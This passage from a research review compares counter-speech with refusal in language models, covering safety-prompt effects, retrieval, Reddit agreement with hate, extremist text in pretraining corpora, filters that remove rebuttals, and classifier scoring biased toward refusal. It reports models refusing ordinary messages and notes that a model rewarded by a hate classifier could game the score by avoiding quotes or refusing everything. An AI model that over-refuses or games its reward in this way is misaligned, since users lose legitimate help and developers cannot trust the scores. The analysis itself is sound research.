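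A later experiment in the thesis suggests a simpler remedy, which is to leave general safety instructions out of the prompt. It used an early version of Mistral, a model without safety training, to answer 227 messages based mainly on posts from a white supremacist forum. In half the tests, the instructions included a general request to be caring, avoid harmful content and promote positivity. Seventeen volunteers rated a sample of the replies. Replies written without the request scored 3.38 out of 5 for the strength and logic of their arguments, compared with 3.04 for those written with it. Both sets scored 4.59 for politeness and defence of the targeted group. With the request, the model more often filled its two-sentence replies with phrases about what "we should strive to" do.

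Arguments also seemed to improve when the model's instructions spelled out the stereotype behind the message, scoring 3.38, compared with 3.18 when the model answered the message as a whole. Some vagueness may come from general safety instructions, which a developer can test in an afternoon. The experiment can't show whether refusal training has the same effect, because the researchers changed only the prompt.

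### Looking up evidence

A model can't be specific about employment rates without the figures. Retrieval addresses this by finding relevant documents and giving them to the model before it writes. Damo and colleagues built a library of 32,792 documents from the United Nations, the European Union's legal database and the EU's human rights agency. They avoided the open web because a search might return misinformation.

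Their system divides the library into about 3.2 million short passages. Given a hateful message, it finds the three passages that match best, either by shared words or similar meaning. A language model summarises each passage, then writes a reply of no more than two sentences based on the summaries. The researchers tried each of three search methods with each of four language models, which gave twelve replies to each message.

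The system's replies were more varied and better grounded in facts than those of the same models without retrieval, and people judged them more effective. Damo and colleagues also found that raters who belonged to the group under attack saw the replies differently from raters who didn't, and that retrieval narrowed this gap but didn't close it. This difference matters for all the ratings above, because researchers rarely ask whether raters belong to the group a reply is meant to defend.

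The choice of library limits what such a system can say. The library holds more than 8,000 documents found by searching for women, but only 417 for Muslims and 186 for LGBT+ people. A UN resolution may affirm Muslims' right to work without giving figures on how many have jobs. The documents also go back to 2000, and Bonaldi warns that answering a claim about this year with old statistics weakens the reply. Citing the UN is also unlikely to persuade someone who thinks international institutions hide the truth.

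Models that use retrieval still need people to check their replies. Damo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini in which experts often had to edit replies from models that had been given evidence. An NGO can make those edits before posting, but nobody edits an assistant's reply before the user reads it.

### What NGO staff find missing

Dinkar and colleagues held discussion groups with five British charities that work on online violence against women. They showed participants real hateful posts and asked how best to respond. Before suggesting any reply, the participants wanted to know when the post had appeared, how many people had seen it, how many followers its author had and whether the author knew the victim.

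The charities would write different replies depending on the answers. Two of them favoured sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, but preferred a kinder question, such as "What if this was your sister?", for a young person at risk of being drawn further in. Old posts might be better left alone, since a reply could bring them new attention. Some charities had strict rules against engaging with abusers and would write for the victim and bystanders instead.

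Existing counter-speech datasets record very little about the people involved. Dinkar and colleagues found that about 43% of the resources they reviewed don't identify which group the hate targets. As far as they could tell, none records whether a reply addresses the abuser, the victim or the onlookers. If a lonely 15-year-old and a celebrity post the same words, a model trained on such data has no way to learn that the two posts call for different replies.

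The charities also had views on how a bot should present itself. The group of young survivors agreed that any generated reply should say that a machine wrote it. They didn't want the bot to have a female persona, because people might dismiss what it said, but they disagreed about whether a male or a neutral one would be better. Another charity worried that a bot could reinforce stereotypes about humourless feminists. All five charities share one specialism, and groups that deal with racism or religious hatred might ask for other things. Still, the charities asked first about the people involved, and the datasets contain little information beyond the text.

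### Public replies and private chats

Most of these replies imitate something a person would post to a stranger in public, whereas an assistant answers its own user in private. The assistant can't see how many followers the user has and has little need to. It does need to know what the user came for and what was said earlier in the conversation, which single pairs of messages and replies also leave out.

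Moving from public posts to private chat affects some kinds of reply more than others. Warnings are the most common type in *CROWDCOUNTER*, with 980 examples, and many say that online posts are permanent. In a private chat, that is irrelevant or sounds like a threat from the company that keeps the logs. Another 803 replies use shaming, which shows onlookers that a remark was unacceptable. Without onlookers, it only scolds the user, a fault critics already find in refusals. Questions about evidence and corrections of false claims still work much better in private than warnings or shaming, because they address the person who made the claim.

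A person who replies to a stranger's post can also leave the conversation, whereas an assistant's user may answer within seconds, perhaps by asking for a source. Five of the six datasets don't include that second exchange. DIALOCONAN does, and is the closest in form to a conversation with an assistant, but it draws on its authors' experience of arguing on social media. Someone who opens an assistant for help with a letter is in a different position from someone who has just posted an opinion publicly.

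The datasets also lack the requests for hateful text that chatbots often receive. They are even less useful for abuse aimed at the assistant. The closest match is Chung and Bright's collection of abuse aimed at footballers, but its replies came from other people on Twitter, not from the player being insulted. An assistant can't learn from any of the six datasets how to answer "you're useless" when the remark is about the assistant itself.

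A developer could reduce the mismatch by filtering the replies. Saha and colleagues labelled theirs by type, so anyone can remove the warnings, and Poudhar and colleagues' labels allow the same for a fifth of Multi-target CONAN. Removing replies meant for bystanders would take longer because no dataset marks them. Someone would have to read each reply and decide whether it would still make sense without bystanders.

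## What ordinary online conversation teaches about hostility

The largest purpose-built counter-speech dataset has about 29,000 replies, while pretraining uses billions of documents, including a huge number of ordinary online arguments. Developers would have little need to collect more replies if those arguments already taught models to answer hatred well, but people in them very often respond to hatred by agreeing with it.

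### Agreement on Reddit

*Just Say No* (Baheti, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied how people on Reddit reply to offensive comments. Crowdworkers read 2,000 threads from 2019 and marked which comments were offensive and whether each reply agreed, disagreed or stayed neutral. Of the replies to offensive comments, 42% agreed, compared with 13% of replies to safe ones.

The 42% isn't a rate for Reddit as a whole. Half the threads came from forums known for toxicity, and the researchers picked half of all the threads because a classifier had marked the last comment as offensive. But when they ran their own classifiers over 5 million threads, they again found that users were about three times as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one.

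Baheti and colleagues suspect that people avoid replying to offensive comments unless they agree with them. Someone who reads a racist post in disgust and closes the page leaves no reply for a model to learn from. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the replies people did write, so a model that matched them perfectly would agree with 42% of offensive comments and have a very low loss.

Clear disagreement was rare in the 5 million threads, where the researchers' classifier confidently identified only about 10,000 disagreeing replies on any subject. The true number is probably much higher, because the classifier was bad at spotting disagreement, which can be as indirect as "Oh really?" Even at that rate, the 1.5 billion Reddit threads used to pretrain BlenderBot would contain about 3 million disagreeing replies, a hundred times as many replies as the largest counter-speech dataset has.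 Most would be about something other than hatred.

The researchers also generated replies to the 2,000 threads with GPT-3 and with DialoGPT, a chatbot trained on 147 million Reddit threads. Both models were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. Neither had been through the training that shapes today's assistants, so the results show what a model picks up from raw conversation, not how a current product behaves.

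DialoGPT's developers had removed threads containing offensive phrases, which reduced the profanity in its replies more than the offensive opinions. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained profanity, compared with 66% of Reddit users' offensive replies. Baheti and colleagues then tried fine-tuning it on safe, neutral replies. Two annotators judged how the original model, the fine-tuned version and BlenderBot replied to 250 offensive threads.

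| Model | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, retrained | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% | 18.4% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% | 13.6% |

BlenderBot, which was trained on Reddit and then on polite conversations, was the least offensive and agreed the most, often with openings such as "I know right?" It also disagreed the most, so it was polite without being neutral. The retrained DialoGPT mostly learned to stay neutral. The researchers couldn't train it to disagree because they had found too few examples of disagreement.

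These findings offer little evidence about abuse aimed at the assistant. The closest parallel in forum data is a person replying to an insult, and Baheti and colleagues didn't report those exchanges separately. They did find that the two models' offensive responses attacked individuals more than demographic groups. A model trained on such threads might well insult users who insult it.

During pretraining, a model learns which replies are likely in which setting, and a rebuttal is much more likely in a forum whose members dislike bigotry than in one whose members welcome it. A model trained on raw conversation can therefore learn to write both rebuttals and agreement, leaving later training to determine which becomes its usual response to hostility.

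### Extremist documents in Dolma

Reddit threads are only part of what models read. Few developers publish their pretraining data, but Dolma, the corpus behind the OLMo models, is open and has about 3 trillion tokens. In August 2026, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026), in *Beyond the pale*, estimated how much extremist text it contains. They worked in four stages:

1. They drew a random sample of 200,000 documents.
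2. Four open models checked every document against three definitions of extremism, one from the British government and two from researchers. The models also checked each document against all three at once.
3. GPT-4o mini rechecked the documents that the first models had flagged.
4. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, closely read 30 of the texts that Google's Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition.

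The second stage showed that Llama 3.3 was unreliable. It flagged 1,356 documents under a single definition but only 1,262 when a document could meet any of the three definitions. Gemma 4 was more cautious, flagging 390 documents under the combined definitions, and GPT-4o mini confirmed 217 of them.

Of the 30 texts Mattheis read, 10 were extremist and 6 were hate speech without an extremist narrative. Four were news stories, four were heated or violent without being extremist, and four came from political disputes that she couldn't judge without local context. One presented extreme beliefs as mainstream. The last was pushback against extremism and political polarisation, but both models had labelled it extremist.

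If about half of the confirmed documents are extremist or hateful, the sample contains roughly 100 such documents, or 1 in 2,000. Dolma has about 5 billion documents that aren't code, so at that rate it would contain 2.5 million. Nikolaev and Mattheis allow for having overcounted tenfold, which leaves hundreds of thousands. They call this a lower bound because they had no practical way to find extremist documents that the first models had missed. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a paper on cleaning open training data, Dolma's developers had already filtered the dataset with a classifier for hate, so these documents got through that filter.

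The way a corpus stores text can also hide who is arguing with whom. A few of the texts were threads by several people, run together without breaks so that they looked like the work of one author. A model has to infer where the hateful post stops and the objection starts. Another of the hateful or extremist documents came from an investigative archive of leaked extremist chats. The archive presumably exists to expose the people in them, but a model that trains on the chats alone gets the hateful text without any sign of that purpose.

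The single pushback text is a warning that filtering could remove pushback, but it isn't enough to establish a rate. With 1 case in 30, the true share of pushback among confirmed documents could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. Even with an exact share, a developer couldn't calculate how much of the pushback in Dolma the same procedure would remove without also knowing how much it leaves alone.

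### How filters remove the reply along with the hatred

Developers filter pretraining data by web address, forbidden-word list or classifier, and they usually keep or drop whole documents. If someone posts a slur on a page and five people object, a word-list filter deletes all six comments. The filter for the original version of C4, a widely used web corpus, removed every page that contained a word on its list.

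A good rebuttal often repeats the claim it answers, which can make it hard for classifiers to tell from hate speech. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them. A person who says that Jews are born greedy uses those words, while a person who says that this claim comes from medieval stereotypes only mentions them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether classifiers can tell the difference, using hateful statements and expert replies from datasets in the CONAN family.

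| Classifier | Counter-speech flagged as hate | Hate missed |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| RoBERTa hate classifier | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 22.4% |

Perspective, a Google tool that many developers and researchers have used to score text for toxicity, flagged a fifth of the expert replies. To teach GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention, the researchers defined both terms in its prompt, gave examples and asked it to reason step by step. This removed most of its false alarms and only slightly reduced its ability to detect hate.

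GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies with quotation marks, compared with 7.2% of those without. This is only a hint, because the percentages imply that just seven replies had quotation marks. If the difference held up, it would be perverse, since careful writers use quotation marks to distance themselves from someone else's words. The rate also differed by target group, with GPT-4 flagging 12.2% of the replies defending Jews and 1.2% of those defending women.

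Perspective did far worse on harder material. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of short test cases designed to expose weaknesses in hate classifiers, includes two groups of counter-speech. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% of one group and 18.4% of the other. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's, and found that they also wrongly flagged counter-speech, as well as reclaimed slurs, which are insults the targeted group has adopted for itself.

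Google is retiring Perspective, and platforms are turning to general language models instead. The switch may help, given GPT-4's results, but it hasn't solved the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a November audit of nine systems, found that none reliably agreed with members of the affected communities about reclaimed slurs.

Quoted text explains only part of why classifiers rate counter-speech as toxic. In *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024), researchers found that real counter-speech scored as highly toxic, and the scores hardly changed when they deleted quoted passages and replaced common slurs with the word "person". Much of this counter-speech is apparently rude in its own words. Filtering it out of training data removes objections to hatred, but also removes examples that might have taught a model to swear at bigots.

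### The missing measurement

Nobody seems to have measured how much counter-speech pretraining filters remove. That would require finding counter-speech in an unfiltered corpus, running the filter and counting what remains. The classifier tests above come close, but they used short replies, whereas filters score whole pages.

The nearest measurement comes from Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*. They wrote short trigger phrases in the style of the text they wanted to remove, such as a sentence accusing "social justice warriors" of hating white people. A language model then read the start of each document *d* and calculated how likely the trigger phrase *t* would be as its continuation:

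score = log p(t | d)

A high score suggests that the document expresses similar views. But a document written to oppose those views can also score high, because critics of white supremacists use much of the same vocabulary.

Eleven people labelled samples of the documents that the method would remove or keep. Of those to be removed, 9.43% were harmful and 5.86% were either counter-speech or neutral discussion of a sensitive topic. Of those to be kept, the figures were 0.66% and 0.80%. The final filter removed 3.7% of the data. If the labelled samples represent that cut, it removed about 35% of the harmful documents, 22% of the counter-speech and neutral discussion, and 3% of ordinary harmless text. If the samples instead came from a wider cut of the top tenth of scores, the first two figures would be about 61% and 45%. Either way, the filter removed a much larger share of the counter-speech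 and neutral discussion than of ordinary text. But because Ngo and colleagues put counter-speech and neutral discussion in one category, nobody can tell how much of the loss was counter-speech.

A more recent audit is broader but less directly relevant. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested four pretraining filters, including Dolma's, on sentences from the web that mention people's gender or origin. Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure is not the filters' general error rate. The students also judged each sentence out of context.

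In the audit, among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the word list used for C4 caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. When the students explained their decisions, they defended 16 sentences as first-person testimony. A victim's account of abuse isn't counter-speech unless it answers someone, but a model could learn from it why hatred hurts. Stranisci and colleagues didn't count counter-speech separately.

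The web contains plenty of calm writing about hatred that filtering could remove. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort 3 million pages into safe, toxic and "topical", a category for pages that discuss a harmful subject without promoting it. Topical pages about hate and violence, which include news, history and campaigns against hatred, made up 3.5% of FineWeb, a popular filtered corpus, while toxic pages on the same subjects made up 0.3%. In unfiltered Common Crawl, the shares were 1.2% and 0.2%. The higher topical share in FineWeb doesn't prove that its filters keep such pages, because they also remove other material, such as shopping sites, which raises the share of everything left.

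Mendu and colleagues built a filter to keep topical pages. Even so, judged against GPT-4o's labels, only 59% of the pages it marked as toxic for hate and violence were toxic, and it found only 44% of the toxic ones. Most of the pages it wrongly marked as toxic were reporting someone else's hateful statement.

### Pretraining on 4chan

Filtering can also make a model worse at recognising hatred. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, 2023) trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered data. Removing documents that Perspective scored as toxic made the models write less toxic text but perform worse on other tasks. Removing the least toxic documents instead brought some targeted benefits. Methods other than pretraining filters can also cause harm. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*,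 2021) used such methods to make GPT-2 less toxic, and it became worse at predicting harmless tweets that mentioned minorities, because the labelled data behind those methods linked these mentions with toxicity.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racism and abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table shows Perspective's toxicity scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of prompts about 13 demographic groups.

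| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, as expected. With any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the other model. The difference was largest with steering, which pushed the model away from a direction associated with toxicity.

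Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts share directions. If *v* is the direction for a concept, with length 1, the entanglement of concept *i* is its largest overlap with any other:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, for all j ≠ i

If the directions for toxicity and religion overlapped by 0.5, pushing a model 8 units away from toxicity would also push it 4 units away from religion, and it might start avoiding harmless remarks about Islam. In a toy model with 12 patterns and only 4 dimensions, the researchers found that rare patterns were the most entangled and became less so as they appeared more often in the training data. By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may not represent toxicity clearly apart from other concepts. In the real models, simple classifiers applied to the internal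 activations did detect toxic text slightly better after the models were trained on 4chan data.

The researchers also cite earlier findings that later training tends to bypass a model's ability to produce toxic text rather than erase it. They argue that if the ability remains anyway, it is better for the model to recognise toxicity clearly.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's. Weak steering was the better tradeoff, since it left the 4chan model less toxic and more fluent than the clean model was under strong steering. Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. The models were also very small, so the best proportion for a large one could be quite different.

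This result concerns hatred rather than answers to hatred, so it doesn't show that counter-speech data would help. Li and colleagues chose 4chan because it was toxic, and they didn't compare it with threads in which people objected. Their test also scores a model on whether it sounds toxic, so it might pass polite agreement with a bigot and fail a rebuttal that quotes the insult. Hate classifiers generally have this problem when they are used to score replies.

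The 4chan experiment also complicates the case for counter-speech, because a rebuttal usually comes with the hateful message it answers. If pretraining on such exchanges improved a model, the improvement might come from the hateful messages. To find out, researchers would have to train one model on hateful posts alone, another on the same posts with rebuttals and a third on the same posts with agreeing replies. They would then give all three the same later training and compare how they answer hostile users. Until someone does that, the 4chan experiment is a reason to filter less strictly, which would keep more rebuttals in the training data but also more agreeing replies, which seem to be much more common, at least on Reddit.

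## Does counter-speech beat refusal in direct comparisons?

Nobody seems to have compared counter-speech with refusal in pretraining data, but researchers have compared them in finished models. In the largest comparison, *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) sent more than 26,000 hateful messages to eight model configurations, then tried to stop two of the worst from answering with more hate. Refusal did much better on their main measure, but that measure is biased towards refusal.

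### Eight models without instructions

Of the messages, 4,405 came from the CONAN family of datasets and 22,168 came from DGHS, which has more slurs, insults and threats. Piot and Parapar gave each message to Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro without any instructions. They also tested Mistral with its developer's short safety instruction, which makes eight configurations. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far behind today's, so the rates below are weak evidence about current assistants.

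A hate classifier called MetaHate BERT scored every reply. On the CONAN messages, it flagged 68.17% of Llama 2's replies as hateful and 4.88% of GPT-4's. Annotators then read the replies to 100 messages from each source and sorted them into six types:

- counter-speech
- hate speech
- a follow-up, which continues the conversation without hate or a challenge
- a change of topic
- information
- a stop, meaning a refusal or an error message

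The table combines follow-ups, changes of topic and information under "other". The first figure in each cell is for CONAN and the second for DGHS.

| Model | Counter-speech | Hate | Stop | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 1% / 27% | 80% / 56% | 0% / 0% | 19% / 17% |
| Vicuna | 84% / 16% | 4% / 58% | 3% / 2% | 9% / 24% |
| Llama 3 | 22% / 15% | 55% / 61% | 0% / 1% | 23% / 23% |
| Mistral | 14% / 4% | 69% / 68% | 1% / 1% | 16% / 27% |
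| Mistral with safety instruction | 24% / 16% | 32% / 41% | 34% / 17% | 10% / 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96% / 67% | 0% / 7% | 2% / 13% | 2% / 13% |
| GPT-4 | 71% / 86% | 0% / 0% | 2% / 4% | 27% / 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 10% / 66% | 1% / 1% | 81% / 28% | 8% / 5% |

These rates of hate are probably too high, because the researchers picked messages for which the classifier had flagged at least one model's reply. Some of the hateful replies also read like continuations of the message instead of answers to it, possibly because a model with no instructions did not treat the message as coming from a user.

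Neither GPT-4 nor Gemini Pro produced much hate in response to the CONAN messages, but GPT-4 usually argued and Gemini usually refused. A count of hateful replies would miss that difference. One of the sample follow-ups asks why someone posted a video and what the user thinks of it. ProsocialDialog's crowdworkers learned to open with questions like these, but the six types don't count them as counter-speech.

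### Counter-speech prompts, stop prompts and fine-tuning

Piot and Parapar then tried three remedies on Llama 2 and Mistral. Two were prompts that told the model it was a conversational assistant meant to create a safe space. One prompt told it to answer hate speech with counter-speech, and the other with "I cannot engage with this conversation." The third remedy was to fine-tune the model for 1,000 steps on a large hate speech dataset in which the reply to every example was that same sentence.

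The table shows the share of replies that the classifier flagged as hateful.

| Model and messages | No instructions | Counter-speech prompt | Stop prompt | Fine-tuned on the stop message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CONAN | 68.17% | 11.13% | 0.56% | 0.94% |
| Llama 2, DGHS | 34.64% | 3.38% | 0.71% | 0.55% |
| Mistral, CONAN | 59.30% | 16.40% | 0.60% | 21.04% |
| Mistral, DGHS | 42.55% | 8.15% | 0.67% | 20.05% |

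All three remedies greatly reduced flagged replies, and the stop prompt nearly eliminated them. Part of the improvement from both prompts may come from telling the model that it is an assistant talking to someone. Fine-tuning worked as well as the stop prompt for Llama 2, but it left Mistral with more flagged replies than the counter-speech prompt did.

This study does not compare refusals with counter-speech as training data. Piot and Parapar trained models to refuse but only prompted them to write counter-speech, so no model in the study learned from human rebuttals. They also fine-tuned only on refusals and didn't test the models on harmless messages, so a model that answered every message with "I cannot engage with this conversation" would have scored a perfect 0%.

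### Why the score favours refusal

A flagged reply can be real hate or a false alarm. If the false alarms all come from counter-speech, the score is roughly:

score = h · d + c · f

*h* is the share of replies that are hateful, *d* is the share of hateful replies that the classifier catches, *c* is the share of replies that are counter-speech, and *f* is the share of counter-speech that the classifier wrongly flags. A fixed stop message adds nothing to either term because it is always the same harmless sentence.

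The researchers had people read 100 of the replies that each model wrote to each set of messages under the counter-speech prompt.

| Model and messages | Counter-speech, according to people | Hateful, according to people | Flagged by the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CONAN | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Llama 2, DGHS | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Mistral, CONAN | 93% | 4% | 19% |
| Mistral, DGHS | 100% | 0% | 18% |

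For Llama 2 on CONAN, *h* is 0, *c* is 1 and *f* is 0.10, so the score is 10% even though the readers found no hate. That is close to the 11.13% for the full set of CONAN messages, so most of the gap between the counter-speech prompt and the stop prompt could be false alarms. By the same formula, a model that refused 98% of the time and wrote something hateful the other 2% would score at most 2%, while one that rebutted every message without hate would score 10%. But the human reading doesn't prove that the prompts were equally safe. With no hateful replies in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and four of Mistral's replies to CONAN messages were hateful.

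The readers also found a few replies that failed in other ways. Some missed what was hateful about the message, and two of the 400 made something up. In one example, someone asks when there will be awards for "Music of WHITE Origin", a reference to the MOBO (Music of Black Origin) Awards. The model falsely replies that MOBO stands for "Mobile Original Beatbox Operator", not "Music of Black Origin". Supporters of refusal worry about invented facts like this, and a hate classifier isn't designed to detect them.

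Piot and Parapar also tested the classifier as a filter. They took the original replies, written without instructions, and replaced each flagged one with a stock refusal. GPT-3.5 had written 96 counter-speech replies to the CONAN sample and no hateful ones, but the filter replaced 17 of the 96. On the DGHS sample, it replaced 27 of Gemini's 66 counter-speech replies and kept its one hateful reply. It also let through 22 of Llama 2's 56 hateful replies to that sample. These samples may contain unusually many errors, again because of how the researchers picked the messages, but a developer who installed this filter would lose a lot of counter-speech.

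Other research helps explain the false alarms. In the expert counter-speech and misinformation rebuttals that Gligorić and colleagues studied, the longest string of words a reply repeated from the message it answered averaged 3.4 words. When GPT-4 mistook a reply's mention of the original words for a use of them, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies as harmful, compared with 4.5% when it got the distinction right. Hartmann and colleagues found that commercial moderation services often rely on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A rebuttal about Muslim employment can hardly avoid the word "Muslim", which a refusal can easily omit.

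Newer models get lower scores from the same classifier, but the problem remains. In *Think Like a Person Before Responding*, Ngueajio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2025) used it on counter-speech by GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 and Command R7B, a small Cohere model. It flagged between 0.12% and 5.61% of replies, depending on the model, the messages and the prompt. The researchers found that many flagged replies were restating or condemning the hateful message. Others were bad replies, as when Command R7B sometimes answered a sexist slur by speaking as the victim instead of writing counter-speech.

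Asking Command R7B to write as a compassionate NGO worker cut the share of its replies that a classifier flagged from 5.61% to 2.22% on one dataset. That may be a real improvement, or the kinder replies may have contained fewer words that trigger the classifier. If developers used such a classifier as a reward in training, a model could raise its score by no longer quoting the hostile claim or naming the targeted group, and eventually by refusing altogether. Moving to a newer moderation system may not prevent this. In the audit of reclaimed slurs in *Policy Over Purpose*, whether developers had built a system specifically for moderation explained little about how well it handled such language.

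### Politely worded hate

The messages so far were mostly blunt. To test whether wording mattered, Piot and Parapar had Llama 2 rewrite 100 CONAN messages in polite language, and people checked that each one was still hateful. One message, "Refugees are a burden on our society," became a remark that their arrival "can create additional challenges and strains on resources." Plenty of people would call the second version an ordinary political opinion. If they are right, refusing to discuss it would be over-refusal, and rebutting it sternly would be lecturing the user.

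The classifier flagged 75% of the original messages but only 17% of the polite versions, so the researchers had people judge the replies to the polite ones. When the models had no instructions, the human judges rated 26% of Llama 2's replies as hateful, 15% of Mistral's, 6% of Gemini's and 4% of GPT-4's. Piot and Parapar conclude that polite hate provokes less hate in return. That is plausible for Llama 2, since the classifier had flagged 57% of its replies to the original messages. But people didn't label those replies, so some of the drop may come from switching from the classifier to human judges. GPT-4 and Gemini showed no drop, since the classifier had flagged only 3% of GPT-4's replies to the originals and 1% of Gemini's.

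With the counter-speech prompt, 99% of Llama 2's replies to the polite messages were counter-speech and 1% were hateful. For Mistral, the figures were 93% and 5%. With the stop prompt, Llama 2 ended the conversation 90% of the time and Mistral 70%. The models therefore followed the counter-speech prompt more reliably, but the stop prompt may not have led to more hate, because the researchers don't report what the remaining replies contained. Unlike a fixed refusal, counter-speech can be mild when the model isn't sure whether a remark is hateful.

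People who want to argue with an assistant about refugees will often phrase their views politely, which makes hate harder to recognise and therefore harder to refuse. Misjudging the user matters less with counter-speech, because a calm reply about what refugees cost and contribute would suit a bigot and a worried taxpayer about equally well.

### Safety instructions and weaker arguments

A developer who chooses counter-speech still has to decide how cautious the model should be when writing it. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Safer Better?*, using the experiment described earlier from Bonaldi's thesis. Mistral argued better without a general safety instruction, which they call a guardrail.

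The researchers needed a model whose developer hadn't trained it to be safe. They gave two versions of Mistral 113 unsafe prompts, such as requests for jokes about minorities. The first gave unsafe replies to 56.6% of them and the second to 17.7%, so they chose the first. They broke each of the white supremacist forum posts down into premises and a conclusion.

The model countered each argument in four ways. For example, if a user wrote, "Most Muslims are unemployed, therefore they refuse to work," the model could answer the whole message, its weakest part (perhaps the claim about unemployment), its hateful part (that Muslims refuse to work) or the stereotype it implies (that Muslims are lazy). Annotators had marked the weak and hateful parts of each argument beforehand. Volunteers rated each reply from 1 to 5 for cogency, meaning how many supporting arguments it gave and how logical those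 were.

| Part attacked | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Whole message | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| Weakest part | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| Hateful part | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| Implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |
| All replies | 3.04 | 3.38 |

The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.017), though it would narrowly miss significance after a strict correction for the four qualities that the volunteers rated. More than half of the difference came from replies to the whole message, where guardrails lowered cogency by 0.75 points. When the prompt told the model what to attack, guardrails lowered cogency by only about 0.2 points. A developer who wants to keep the safety instruction may therefore be able to recover much of the lost cogency by giving the model a specific target.

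The replies written without guardrails seemed no less safe than those written with them. Their average safety score from OpenAI's moderation tool was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.989. But this result applies only when someone has asked the model for counter-speech. The same model, also without guardrails, gave unsafe replies to more than half of the 113 unsafe prompts. An assistant receives both hateful claims and requests for racist jokes in the same chat window, so its developer can't just delete the safety instruction.

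The experiment compares two ways of writing counter-speech, so it doesn't show whether either would beat a refusal.

### The missing training comparison

No research preprint seems to report a fair test of refusals against human counter-speech as training data, though a developer may have run one privately. In such a test, researchers would fine-tune two copies of the same base model on replies to the same hateful messages, using refusals for one copy and human counter-speech for the other. Both training sets would include the same harmless examples. The researchers would then compare how the copies answer new hateful messages and innocent questions about the same groups.

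Several experiments come close to a direct comparison. Kim and colleagues compared Prost with other dialogue models, but not with a copy of Prost trained to refuse. OpenAI's comparison of refusals with safe completions included a model trained to refuse, but the alternative replies came from models rather than people. In *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (2024), their work on steering replies towards calmer conversations, Hong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on CONAN, Multi-target CONAN and other counter-speech sets to compare ways of producing counter-speech.

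The scoring in that work would make a fairer test than a hate classifier. In one version of its reinforcement learning, a reply earned 2 points if a classifier predicted that the hateful speaker would come back without hate, 1 if they would not come back, and 0 if they would come back with more hate. A refusal that ended the exchange could earn 1 point without automatically beating a good rebuttal.

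*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) compares training a model on human counter-speech with simply asking it for counter-speech. The researchers fine-tuned copies of an instruction-following version of Llama 2 on 500 pairs from Multi-target CONAN, on 2,974 human replies to toxic Reddit comments, or on both. They also trained some copies on about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from political forums on Reddit. The original model and all the fine-tuned copies then answered 128 toxic comments from those forums.

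Nearly 4,800 crowdworkers rated replies from the original model and six other versions. The four fine-tuned versions scored lower than the original on relevance, adequacy, truthfulness and likely persuasiveness, although their replies sounded less artificial. The best-rated version had no extra training, but its prompt included earlier messages from the conversation and some of the user's past comments.

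This result is evidence against the idea that a few thousand human replies will improve a model that can already write counter-speech, but the comparison has weaknesses. Two of the four fine-tuned versions had also trained on ordinary Reddit exchanges, about 19% of which were toxic by Perspective's score. The other two trained only on counter-speech, but they saw the user's past comments and the original model didn't. Seeing those comments probably didn't lower their ratings, since the best-rated version saw such comments too. The raters also agreed with each other very little, and they were guessing how someone else would react.

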